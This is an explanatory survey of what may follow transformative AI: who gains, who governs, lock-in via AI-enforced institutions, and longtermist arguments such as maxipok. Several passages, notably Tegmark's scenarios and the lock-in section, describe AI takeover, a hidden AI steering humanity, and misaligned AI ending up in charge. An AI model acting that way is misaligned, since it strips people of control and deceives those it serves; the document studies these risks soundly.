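# What happens to everyone after transformative AI: who gains, who governs, who lives well, and how that is decided

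## What has to be settled after transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can perform nearly all economically valuable work, with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. No such system exists as of late 2026, but several of the world's largest companies are trying to build one, or something beyond it. If they succeed, something will have to settle who owns the resulting wealth, who makes the rules and what sort of lives people lead. That could be a treaty, a constitution or a long series of business decisions made without the result in mind.

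The term itself comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where it had a wider meaning. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He added a more concrete test, which a technology can pass in any of three ways:

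- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that drives such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at about the cost of a human worker, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It can be an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition directly.

A world could pass this test while people still earned nearly half of all wages, so the narrower sense, nearly all work, better suits the question of what comes after. It is also easier to check. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) fairly objects that it is far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds like common talk of a "fourth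 industrial revolution".

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains. Neither definition covers economic effects, and even with AGI, people would still do the plumbing and nursing until somebody built capable robots. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, the economist Anton Korinek (2024) therefore separately assumes that robots able to do any physical job will follow soon after AGI.

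"Afterwards" then means the period in which most production can go on without human labour. In Korinek's model, output in the industrial age is $Y = A F(K, L)$, where $A$ is technology, $K$ is capital and $L$ is human labour, which is scarce. After AGI and robots, it becomes $Y = A F(K, L + M)$, where $M$ is machines that substitute perfectly for people. If machines supplied 99 units of work for every unit that people supplied, and everyone then stopped working, the total input of work would fall by 1%. People might still have jobs, but the economy would no longer depend on those jobs. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) assumes that machines could replace almost all human labour, with an exception where buyers want things made by hand.

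### Gains, control and wellbeing

For most adults today, a job provides income, some leverage over employers and governments that need their work, and a way to fill their days with something other people value. Without jobs, these become separate problems. *Gains* concern who receives income and owns assets, *control* concerns who can make and change the rules, and *wellbeing* is how well people's lives go. A society can do well on any of these and badly on the others, as a few invented cases show.

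Transformative AI could make everyone rich and still leave almost everyone without a say in how the world is run. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the world economy would have to be for 5% of its output to pay every person $40,000 a year. Paying 7.6 billion people that much would take about $304 trillion a year, so total output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion. That is 50 to 75 times the output of 2017, depending on how currencies are converted, or about six doublings. The income could come from a nine-member board that owns the machines, pays everyone forever, and cannot be removed by any vote, court or strike.

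People with a permanent income of this kind still seem to lack things that matter. The board directs the other 95% of output, and it decides what people may publish, where they may live and whether they may build anything that competes with it. Those who think the board is wrong can only hope that it changes its mind. People also seem to want some power of their own as well as good treatment. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most would rather be certain of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. Outside a thought experiment, people would also have only the board's promise that the income will last for ever.

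The reverse case is a country that has fair elections, honest courts and a free press but owns no AI companies or chip factories and few shares in foreign ones. It used to live by selling its people's labour abroad, and foreign machines now do that work for less. Its citizens control their own laws and can vote for any income guarantee they like, but the country has little money to fund it because those laws give it no claim on income earned outside its borders.

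In the last case people are both rich and free. They own a fair share of the machines and can change any rule they dislike, but machines do everything better than they do, and they find nothing worth getting up for. Neither more money nor a constitutional amendment would obviously help them. It is an open question, and partly a psychological one, whether many people would end up like this, but sharing the gains and control well would not rule it out.

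Who gains, who governs and who lives well are separate questions, but the answer to each can affect the others. Bostrom and colleagues describe one way control could lead to gains: automated police and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the public or wider elites, and its members could then take a larger share of national output. Gains can also lead to control, because money can buy political influence. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a chart of 26 possible futures, treats human control and wellbeing separately, with an axis for each. People surrender control in most of these futures, but that result depends partly on which futures the creators chose, so it is not an estimate of likelihood.

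### Decided outcomes and default outcomes

A default outcome is what results if existing rules, markets and rivalries continue without a deliberate settlement. A decided outcome is one that some person or body chose, knowing roughly what they were choosing. Either kind can be good or bad. A dictator who divided the world's income among his relatives would have decided the outcome. A default outcome also results from choices, millions of them, but each is made for some narrower purpose. Company law, for example, gives profits to shareholders. If machines came to earn most of the world's income, the same law would send that income to the machines' owners, although no legislature ever debated whether they should have it.

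People can gradually lose control in the same way. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a chief executive whose competitors all use AI advisers that decide faster and better. She has to use one too. Its advice is good, and after a while all she does is approve it. Military commanders face the same pressure from their opponents. Nobody in the story wants people to lose control, and each step is sensible for the person who takes it. The mechanism is plausible, but the essay is advocacy, and it claims that the present course strongly points towards a breakdown of society and the end of human control. Bostrom and colleagues are much more careful about wealth and power. They claim only that extreme concentration is more likely in a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times, not that concentration is likely.

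The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, sees little reason to expect market and geopolitical forces to produce anything close to the best possible society. He also presents the case against trying to choose an outcome. Designs for a perfect society have a dreadful record, and Karl Popper's alternative, "piecemeal engineering", was to fix the most urgent problem and then the next. MacAskill replies that the transition would bring many huge problems at once, some of which conflict (faster AI to cure diseases, slower AI to gain time for caution), and that fixing whatever is urgent gives no way to rank them. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. One reader of the essay objected to the word "we", arguing that if people were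 able to agree on where to go, they would have done so already. That is a real difficulty for any attempt to choose an outcome on everyone's behalf.

### Who counts as everyone

The benefits of transformative AI could be shared only among citizens of the countries where the AI companies are, or among everyone alive. Bostrom and colleagues argue for including everyone on grounds of fairness rather than generosity. Building superintelligence may carry some risk of killing everybody. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears part of that risk without having agreed to it, so by ordinary standards of fairness she should share in the benefits if things go well. The argument works only for those who accept that the risk is real, and it doesn't determine the size of her share, but it does cover people who have no vote in the United States or China.

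It applies less easily to future generations, who bear no risk of dying in a transition that happens before they are born. They cannot vote or bargain, yet they may have to live under whatever their predecessors settle, especially if early choices become very hard to reverse, a condition called lock-in. Some writers also include animals and digital minds, meaning AI systems or emulated brains that may have interests of their own. Including more groups changes what a fair settlement would look like. For example, a fund that pays every adult in one rich country may make that country much more equal while widening the gap between countries.

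### How the question took shape

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposed the common good principle, an early and much-quoted answer to the question. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, the principle is that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in line with moral ideals that most people share.

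Bostrom wanted people to adopt the principle early, while nobody knew who would win, because it would then work like insurance. Suppose that ten parties each have a one in ten chance of ending up with 1,000 units of wealth, and that the nine losers get 1 unit each. If they agree in advance to pool everything, each gets about 101. If each party values every tenfold increase in wealth equally, as one step up, the gamble is worth 0.3 steps on average and the pool is worth about two steps for certain, so all ten should sign. A winner who signed afterwards would give up about 90% of its wealth. The case for signing early is weaker if extra wealth stays just as valuable as a party gets richer. A party that cares only about its wealth, and for which twice as much is always twice as good, would expect about 101 units either way and have no reason to sign. According to the summary, such cases could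 become more common, for instance if money could buy extra years of life.

A reader in the same group had the blunter worry that everyone will favour the principle before superintelligence exists, but whoever gets ahead will then refuse to share, particularly with enemies. He proposed tying the projects together so early and so closely that no party could break away, which a statement of principle alone would not do.

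The ethicist Patrick Lin raised another objection to a similar principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018). He worried that talk of shared benefit assumes consequentialism, the view that only results count, which might permit severe harm to a few people for a larger gain to the rest. Bostrom's wording is open to this objection if "all of humanity" means humanity in total, but avoids most of it if the phrase means each person. His later paper with Dafoe and Flynn uses the second reading, under which everyone alive at the transition should get some share.

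The common good principle also leaves a gap concerning control. The board that makes generous payments but cannot be removed could satisfy the principle, at least as far as benefit goes. The 2018 paper partly fills this gap by considering how decisions are made separately from their results, and by treating legitimacy, consent, participation and accountability as things to protect.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark lays out twelve "aftermath" scenarios and leaves readers to say which they want. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them. In two, humans live peacefully beside cyborgs and uploaded minds. The libertarian utopia also includes superintelligences and rests on property rights, while the egalitarian utopia abolishes property and guarantees an income. In four others, an AI holds the most power and people survive. The benevolent dictator rules openly and strictly,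 and most people approve. The protector god preserves people's feeling of being in charge and hides so well that many doubt it exists. The gatekeeper interferes only to stop anyone building another superintelligence, which permanently halts technological progress. The zookeeper keeps some humans, who lament their fate. In the enslaved god scenario, humans confine a superintelligence and use what it makes. In three more, humanity disappears because AI conquerors wipe it out, because humans willingly give way to AI descendants, or because humans destroy themselves before superintelligence arrives. In the remaining two, superintelligence never comes because a surveillance state bans the research ("1984") or because society returns to pre-technological life ("reversion").

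The enslaved god is the most instructive of the twelve scenarios. In it, the technical problem of keeping AI under human command is solved, but Conn's summary leaves open whether the result is good, because that depends on the humans in command. The two utopias differ mainly in who gains. The dictator and protector god scenarios differ in whether people know they have lost control, so choosing between them depends on whether one thinks that knowledge matters in itself.

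*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports the first 14,866 responses to an online questionnaire open to the public. It asked people whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it if it came, what a future civilisation should strive for, and which of the twelve scenarios they preferred. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error below one percentage point, but these respondents chose to take part. The survey accompanied a book about AI on the website of an institute concerned with AI, so it drew people who already cared about the subject, and more responses of the same kind would not have corrected that bias. The survey is better evidence that ordinary people can be asked these questions than of what humanity prefers.

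In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,345 AI researchers rated how much concern eleven worrying scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. 73% thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of AI worsening economic inequality. We cannot tell from these ratings whether respondents thought the outcomes were likely or only that they would be very bad.

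### How soon

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have differed by decades. Korinek reports that in the 2010s the median estimate among AI researchers fell in the second half of this century. Some prominent people in the field later named much earlier dates. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, said he expected AGI in 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043), though "without much confidence". In early 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it was about five years away (roughly 2029). Two men's opinions carry less weight than a survey would, especially when one of them runs a company that is trying to build AGI. But Karnofsky complained in 2016 that most survey respondents seemed to answer off the cuff, and he thought that only a very uncertain view of the date was defensible. International rules commonly take years or decades to negotiate, so anyone who expects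 AGI by about 2029 will think the work on a settlement is already late. Someone who expects it after 2050 has a generation or so, and can reasonably hope that people nearer the time will understand the problem better.

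## Whether early choices can last

Who decides ownership and government after transformative AI matters more if nobody can change the decision later. A later parliament can repeal a bad tax law, but a bad constitution that nobody could ever amend would do damage for as long as there were people to live under it, which could be millions of years. Most attempts to control the long-term future have failed within a few generations, so the idea that this century's choices might last needs an argument.

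### The value of the future as an area

In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) argues that humanity might survive for millions, billions or even trillions of years, so the expected value of its future is enormous. He also argues that some actions available now would change the course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount. He concludes that, in terms of good and bad consequences, doing what is best for that course matters most.

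Beckstead called this course the world's development trajectory, a rough summary of how rich, happy and technically capable people are over time. EA Forum's *Trajectory change* defines a trajectory change as a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future. MIRI's interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013) gives reducing the risk of extinction as an example. Later writers mostly keep the term for other kinds of lasting change, and it has that narrower sense here.

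Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, turns the idea into a graph. The height of his curve, $v(t)$, is how well things are going for humanity at time $t$, and the area under it is the value of the whole future:

$$V = \int_0^{\tau} v(t)\,dt = \bar{v}\,\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the date when humanity's future ends and $\bar{v}$ is the average height until then. A future that is twice as long, or twice as good on average, is worth twice as much. The method works only if value adds up over time and a good year counts the same whenever it comes. People who care about the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live can't use it, and it leaves out moral rules unrelated to value.

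The table applies Ord's formulas to an invented future in which humanity lasts a million years. The present year is worth 1 unit, the average future year 8 and the final year 10, so the whole future is worth 8 million units.

| Change | Ord's formula | Worth in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement: everything happens one year sooner | $(v_\tau - v_0)\,\delta t$ | +9 |
| The same, but the end also comes a year sooner | $-v_0\,\delta t$ | −1 |
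| Speed-up: progress runs 1% faster for ever | $(v_\tau - \bar{v})(1 - 1/\gamma_t)\,\tau$ | about +19,800 |
| The same, but the end also comes sooner | $-\bar{v}\,(1 - 1/\gamma_t)\,\tau$ | about −79,200 |
| Gain: every year is better by 0.1 units | $\tau\,\delta v$ | +100,000 |
| Enhancement: every year is 1% better | $(\gamma_v - 1)\,\bar{v}\,\tau$ | +80,000 |
| Survival: the chance of getting through a near-term catastrophe rises from 80% to 81% | $(\gamma_p - 1)\,\bar{v}\,\tau$ | +100,000 |

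(The 20% risk in the last row would shrink every other row by the same factor, so Ord leaves it out of the comparison.)

Advancing all progress by a year is worth surprisingly little. It replaces one year at today's level with one at the final level, a benefit that is the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion. If faster progress also brings the end nearer, for instance because a dangerous technology causes the end, the only effect is to skip a year. By contrast, raising the level of every year, or the chance of having those years at all, is worth more the longer the future is. If the future lasts a million years, Ord estimates that a one-year advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, which he thinks is much easier to achieve.

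The large numbers in the table all depend on the change being permanent. A scientific discovery improves every later year, but somebody else would usually have made it before long, so the first discoverer gets credit only for the years in between. Even a change as large as farming began independently in at least five places. Ord calls this a serious challenge to many proposed enhancements. He suggests that the enhancements that withstand it best are those made before some point when society's values become fixed, because nobody would make the same improvement afterwards.

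### How AI could hold a society in place

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2023) argue that it is technically possible for a group with dominant power to build an institution that pursues almost any aim it is given for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They assume AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They say little about whether anyone will build such an institution.

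Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at some time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that time and is much less uncertain afterwards. Other definitions depend on whether anyone can change the feature. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), points out that these would miss some of the most important cases. A ruler who could free his subjects at any moment, but never will, has locked in their condition just as much as a ruler who is unable to free them. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for a very long time and remains open to argument.

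To last, an institution needs a record of its purpose. Written records leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. A stored AI system could answer such questions if the founders had spent long enough discussing hard cases with it. An emulated human brain could too, if anyone learns to make one.

The record must also survive. Suppose that three computers each hold a copy of one piece of information, that each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong in any year, and that the machines compare copies every year and overwrite the odd one out. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail in the same year:

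$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

That is about 0.03%, so the information would last some 3,400 years on average instead of 100. With five copies the average is about 100,000 years, and with seven it is nearly 3 million. Real computers store many pieces of information and also have to work with them, but the extra hardware needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of operations. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteor would destroy every copy in a building, which is a reason to scatter them around the world. More copies would not fix a mistake in the original, because they would all contain it.

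Someone must then apply the old aims to new cases. The AI systems that do this must learn about a changing world, and what they learn might shift their values. Finnveden and colleagues propose restarting the original system for each important decision, so that it has had no time to change. Several copies could receive the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. MacAskill likens this to a Supreme Court that could bring back Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant. The systems doing everyday work would often return to a tested state, and copies that had learned less would monitor them. If the copies could not agree on a question, a cautious institution might pick a safe answer and avoid the subject from then on, and an extreme one could forbid philosophy altogether.

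None of this works unless people can make AI systems whose goals reliably match what their makers intend. This is the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in needs only an easier version, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution could ban its competitors' AI and test its own for as long as it liked. They are still less certain of this part of their case, because they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge rather than ordinary politics to return.

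The last step is enforcement. Bostrom and colleagues noted that automated police could free a regime from needing public support. Loyal AI systems could also replace its soldiers and officials, and would never have to give way to successors with different aims. They could also watch everybody. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, which together probably have at least about as much computing power as a human brain. Running that many chips around the clock for each of 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, two decades would reduce the cost to about $20 trillion a year, which a much richer economy could afford. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary, since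 it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving for space without permission.

Natural disasters would be a minor threat. The authors cite Ord's estimate that such disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending or permanently wrecking civilisation this century, or roughly one in a million per year. Machines with their own power supply could survive a darkened sky that would starve people. The remaining threats are alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable energy, and surprises in physics. Setting aliens aside, the authors think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. That is about seventy times the present age of the universe, and they concede that people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years. They are also confident that a society could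 remain stable on Earth for millions of years, which is easier to accept because a society willing to give up growth and new technology would have far less to adapt to.

### Rulers, successors and star systems

The institution in that argument starts out with uncontested power over the world. MacAskill describes several ways early choices could last, some of which don't require such power. For example, two rival countries could sign a treaty and give all their military and police AI the goal of upholding it. Each would have to check the other's systems, which would require much better methods for reading an AI's goals than exist today. If they could do that, both might prefer a treaty neither could break to preparing for war.

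Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind into a computer and then filling the Politburo, the army and the police with further copies. Death has ended many regimes' policies, but longer life alone might do less to keep a ruler in power than this example suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most lose power for other reasons. In MacAskill's example, the loyal copies seem to protect Stalin's rule more than his long life does.

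Early choices could also last if people design their successors to share their values. Most new minds after AGI would probably be AI systems, whose makers could choose their preferences, and parents might one day be able to do the same for their children. A dictator would not need to spy on a population that was made to love him. A free society could also entrench its values this way. Moral progress may depend on children disagreeing with their parents about some things. If slave-owning societies had been able to fix their children's moral views, abolition might have had very few supporters. Adults could fix their own views too. For example, a believer might choose to become unable to doubt, perhaps under pressure from neighbours who had already done so.

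Space settlement could make choices permanent without anyone intending it. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles it first can keep it. The owners might later sell or give away some of what they hold, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one, whether that came from a race, an auction or a treaty. Settlement could happen early. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Resources in the solar system could matter sooner. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* raises the possibility that a country or company with a temporary technical lead could seize the unclaimed ones, including perhaps a billion times the solar energy that reaches Earth, and outgrow everyone else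 without attacking anyone.

A regime could become lasting in stages, without having the means to last for ever at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who secure their position for ten years, use that time to secure twenty more, and then forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose that each stage is twice as long as the one before and has a 90% chance of success. Seventeen stages would take the regime past 1.3 million years, and the chance of getting through all of them is about 17%. A regime with a constant one-in-ten chance of falling every decade would have almost no chance of lasting that long. The difference comes from the assumption that each success makes the regime safer. That assumption is the part of the argument most open to challenge, because regimes can also grow rigid or forget how to deal with dangers they haven't met for a while.

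### Whether it is likely soon

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely its possible values are spread, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He thinks the events he describes are likely enough to be worth preparing for, but he is not confident that they will happen.

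He gives a number for only one of his premises. When he wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. For the other premises, he argues that a small lead in AI could grow into a decisive one, that rulers have always tried to entrench themselves, and that superintelligent advisers would tell them how. Lock-in by this route would require several things to happen together. If AGI has a 90% chance, and there is a 50% chance each that the AI is controllable, that somebody powerful enough tries to fix the future with it, and that the attempt holds, the chance of all four is about 11%. The 50% figures are invented, and separate routes such as space settlement would add to the total. Still, a person can find each step quite plausible and be far from thinking that lock-in this century is likely.

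There is also a general argument that society must eventually settle into a permanent state. If there is some fixed chance each year of entering a state that never ends, the world will almost certainly enter one given enough time. Finnveden and colleagues find this persuasive, and it is persuasive about the very long run, but it does not show that this will happen soon. With a chance of 0.1% a year, the world would have a 63% chance of locking in within a thousand years but only about a 7% chance within 75.

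The better argument for expecting long-lasting institutions soon is that rulers would have ordinary reasons to build them. AI could pack decades of technical and political upheaval into a few years. Leaders who wanted only to keep their jobs, or to live out their lives in peace, would then need much stronger institutions than they have now, such as automated security forces, constant checks on AI systems, and international agreements with central enforcement. Once those existed, making them last another thousand years might take little extra effort.

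However, people may not want to bind themselves. Finnveden and colleagues allow that almost no humans might choose an institution whose goal they could not later change, and that most people might come to similar views after enough thought. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak point in his own case for the importance of this century and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". The later *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail about feasibility but has only a few pages on likelihood, so the claim that lock-in is possible has much better support than the claim that it will probably happen in the lifetime of people now alive. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures*, a reader's response to the series that contains MacAskill's essay, accepts that his proposals should improve the future on average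 if a good deal of persistent path-dependence does arise this century.

### Drift, competition and failed empires

Critics of lock-in can point out that values change even when nobody wants them to. People reinterpret their constitutions and scriptures until the founders would hardly recognise them. Frequently resetting an AI to its original state would avoid many of the causes of change in humans, such as ageing and social pressure, but the AI would still have to learn about new situations. For example, an AI told to preserve democracy must decide what counts as a vote when one citizen can make a million copies of herself. The original system may have no view about that, and two fresh copies of it might reach different answers.

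An institution could avoid such questions by halting the changes that raise them, but it would have to stop everyone else as well, and if it stopped technology too soon it might never leave Earth. If careful moral thought tends to lead everyone to the same conclusions, institutions that keep thinking will converge wherever they start, and early choices will matter less. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim about a wide range of values would then be false for such institutions, though still true of those that refuse to think.

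Competition is a separate threat to fixed aims. If two blocs start at equal size, and one grows at 3% a year while the other grows at 2% because it spends more on its religion, the first will be about 130 times larger after 500 years. Over long periods, it seems that whoever cares most about growth will come to dominate, and any other aim will be displaced.

The usual reply is that an actor's ultimate aims need not slow its growth if its AI is loyal. A patient state that wants temples has the same reason to invest first as a state that wants power for its own sake, and it can build the temples later. This doesn't work for people who think God wants the temples now. A world power with no rivals would escape the problem. So would the owners of well-defended star systems, because faster-growing neighbours couldn't conquer them and would eventually run out of unclaimed resources. Defenders have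 had the advantage before, with castles and later with trenches, but new weapons ended it each time. Defence would make borders permanent only if it kept the advantage until no important weapons were left to invent, and nobody knows whether physics allows that.

The simplest objection to the idea that early choices could last is that past regimes have fallen. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies destroyed it. Finnveden and colleagues attribute such failures to foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion, and argue that AI could remove each of these causes. A world government would have no foreigners to invade it, and machines would not age or join coups. This is only a partial answer, because it covers the known causes of failure, and a society unlike any before it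 could fail in new ways.

Although many empires have disappeared, some early choices have had lasting effects. MacAskill notes that the American founders' liberal values have lasted, in modified form, for about 250 years. If the United States went on to lead in superintelligence and built those values into AI-enforced institutions, the founders would have shaped the very long-term future. Destroying a rival belief system can also have effects that outlast the destroyer's power. The crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a dissenting Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. It did not return even after the popes lost much of their power over what Europeans believe.

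### A hundred years or a million

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on effects in the far future. He focuses on attempts to put the world into a better state that will then persist. Such an attempt must meet four conditions: the new state must be much better than its absence, someone must be able to make it more likely, it must last once it exists, and its absence must also last if it does not come about.

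In his model, each year brings some chance $r$ of an outside event that makes the original choice irrelevant. If $r$ stays the same, the chance that the effect survives for $t$ years is about $e^{-rt}$, and its expected duration is

$$\int_0^{\infty} e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{1}{r}$$

If an effect has a yearly chance $r$ of ending, and $r$ is 1%, the effect lasts 100 years on average and has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. If $r$ is one in a million, it lasts a million years on average and has a 99.9% chance of lasting a thousand.

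An early choice can also stop making a difference because something good would have happened anyway. Suppose a reform has a 1% chance each year of being undone, and that without the reformers, somebody else would have had a 4% chance each year of achieving it. The difference the reformers make then fades at about 5% a year and lasts about 20 years on average. By the same reasoning, even extinction is less final than it looks. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth if most other mammals survived, and he puts the chance that aliens would settle this region of space if humans did not at about half. If each had an even chance and the two were independent, there would be a 75% chance of at least one happening.

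The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Tarsney's paper gives a case to which the model applies. Spending $1 million on public health in poor countries yields about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The alternative is to spend it on research to prevent a pandemic that could destroy civilisation. Suppose that civilisation would otherwise hold steady at 10 billion people, each living one healthy year per year. The research then breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by $p$, where

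$$p \times \frac{10^{10}}{r} = 10^{4}$$

$p$ has to be one in 100 million if $r$ is 1%, but only one in a trillion if $r$ is one in a million. The population figure is invented, but the ratio between the two answers does not depend on it. Space settlement makes $r$ matter more. In Tarsney's other model, people spread outwards in all directions, so the resources they can use grow with the cube of time. Once that growth is under way, expected value is proportional to $1/r^4$. Cutting $r$ from 1% to one in a million then multiplies the value by $10^{16}$ instead of $10^4$.

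It is hard to be sure that $r$ is high, and even a little doubt greatly increases how long we should expect an effect to last. Someone who is 99% confident that $r$ is 1%, and gives the remaining 1% to one in a million, should expect an effect to last about 10,100 years on average. Nearly all of that average comes from the possibility she thinks is only 1% likely. Tarsney's verdict is therefore mixed. The case for focusing on the far future looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible views of the facts it depends on minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs. Many people would refuse to risk much on such chances, and Tarsney leaves open whether they are wrong.

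The rate $r$ is roughly the sum of the yearly chances of everything that could upset a settlement, so the choice between 1% and one in a million depends on which dangers remain. Ten dangers of 0.1% each make 1%. Removing nine of them raises the expected duration from 100 years to 1,000, which is still far short of a million. For the lower figure to be right, the AI systems must stay loyal, outsiders must be unable to overthrow the settlement, and the people or machines in charge must almost never change their minds. Anyone who doubts one of these conditions should use a rate much closer to the historical one. The model also assumes that $r$ is constant. If surviving makes a regime safer, as MacAskill supposes, then its first few decades are a poor guide to its later chances, and a simple average would understate how long it might last.

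A long-lasting effect is also useful to a planner only if they can tell whether it will be good or bad. Tarsney cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts' political and economic predictions became less accurate as they looked further ahead, and were only somewhat better than chance at about five years. Nobody has a comparable set of forecasts that look ahead more than a century. This evidence counts heavily against detailed plans for the year 3000, but less against trying to prevent a permanent dictatorship, which requires only a judgement that the dictatorship would probably be worse than the alternative.

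## How much depends on what happens if humanity survives

People who want to improve the long-term future can try to ensure that humanity survives, or try to make the future better if it does. Most of their work so far has gone into survival, partly because of a short paper by Nick Bostrom.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay in developing it loses lives that people could have enjoyed. He nonetheless concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should care much more about safety than speed. A year's delay loses only a tiny part of a very long future, while extinction loses all of it, as in Ord's comparison of faster progress with survival. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use the phrase for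 the loss from a failed or flawed expansion into space, rather than the loss from delay.

Bostrom also proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Humans could survive such a catastrophe if, for example, an AI with worthless aims took over the world and kept some people alive, much as people keep giant pandas.

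William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They imagine a century in which small terrorist groups could use engineered diseases to kill everyone, and the risk that one of them succeeds is 1%. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. The effect of any such choice has two parts:

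$$\Delta EV = (P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b)$$

$P$ is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, $K$ is the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, and $x$ and $b$ stand for acting and doing nothing. If a future without the government is worth 100, the first part is +1 and the second is −5. The government makes things worse by 4 overall, but anyone who followed maxipok strictly would set it up.

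### All or nothing

Maxipok would be a good guide if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, because then only the chance of getting one of the good futures would matter. MacAskill and Assadi call this premise Dichotomy. Bostrom, who proposed Maxipok, wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously.

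He also suggested that they might divide in this way because any sufficiently good civilisation would keep improving until it was close to ideal. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid moral arguments in case they changed his mind. People's values might still converge in a freer society, but Dichotomy holds only if they converge almost everywhere.

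Another possible reason is that the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that a future without it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi offer a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Anyone who prefers the first option seems to think that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have known. Humans did not evolve to be happy, though, so their experience may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

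The paper's best argument against Dichotomy is that different groups may end up with different parts of space. If one group uses a tenth of all resources in the best way and the others waste theirs, the future is worth about a tenth of the best possible. If that group's share rose to 11%, the future would be worth about 11% of the best possible, even though no catastrophe had been prevented. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, objected that with a vast number of groups the differences would average out, and nobody could do much to change the average. This might well be true, but the objection is about how easily people can improve the future, not whether there are intermediate futures to aim for.

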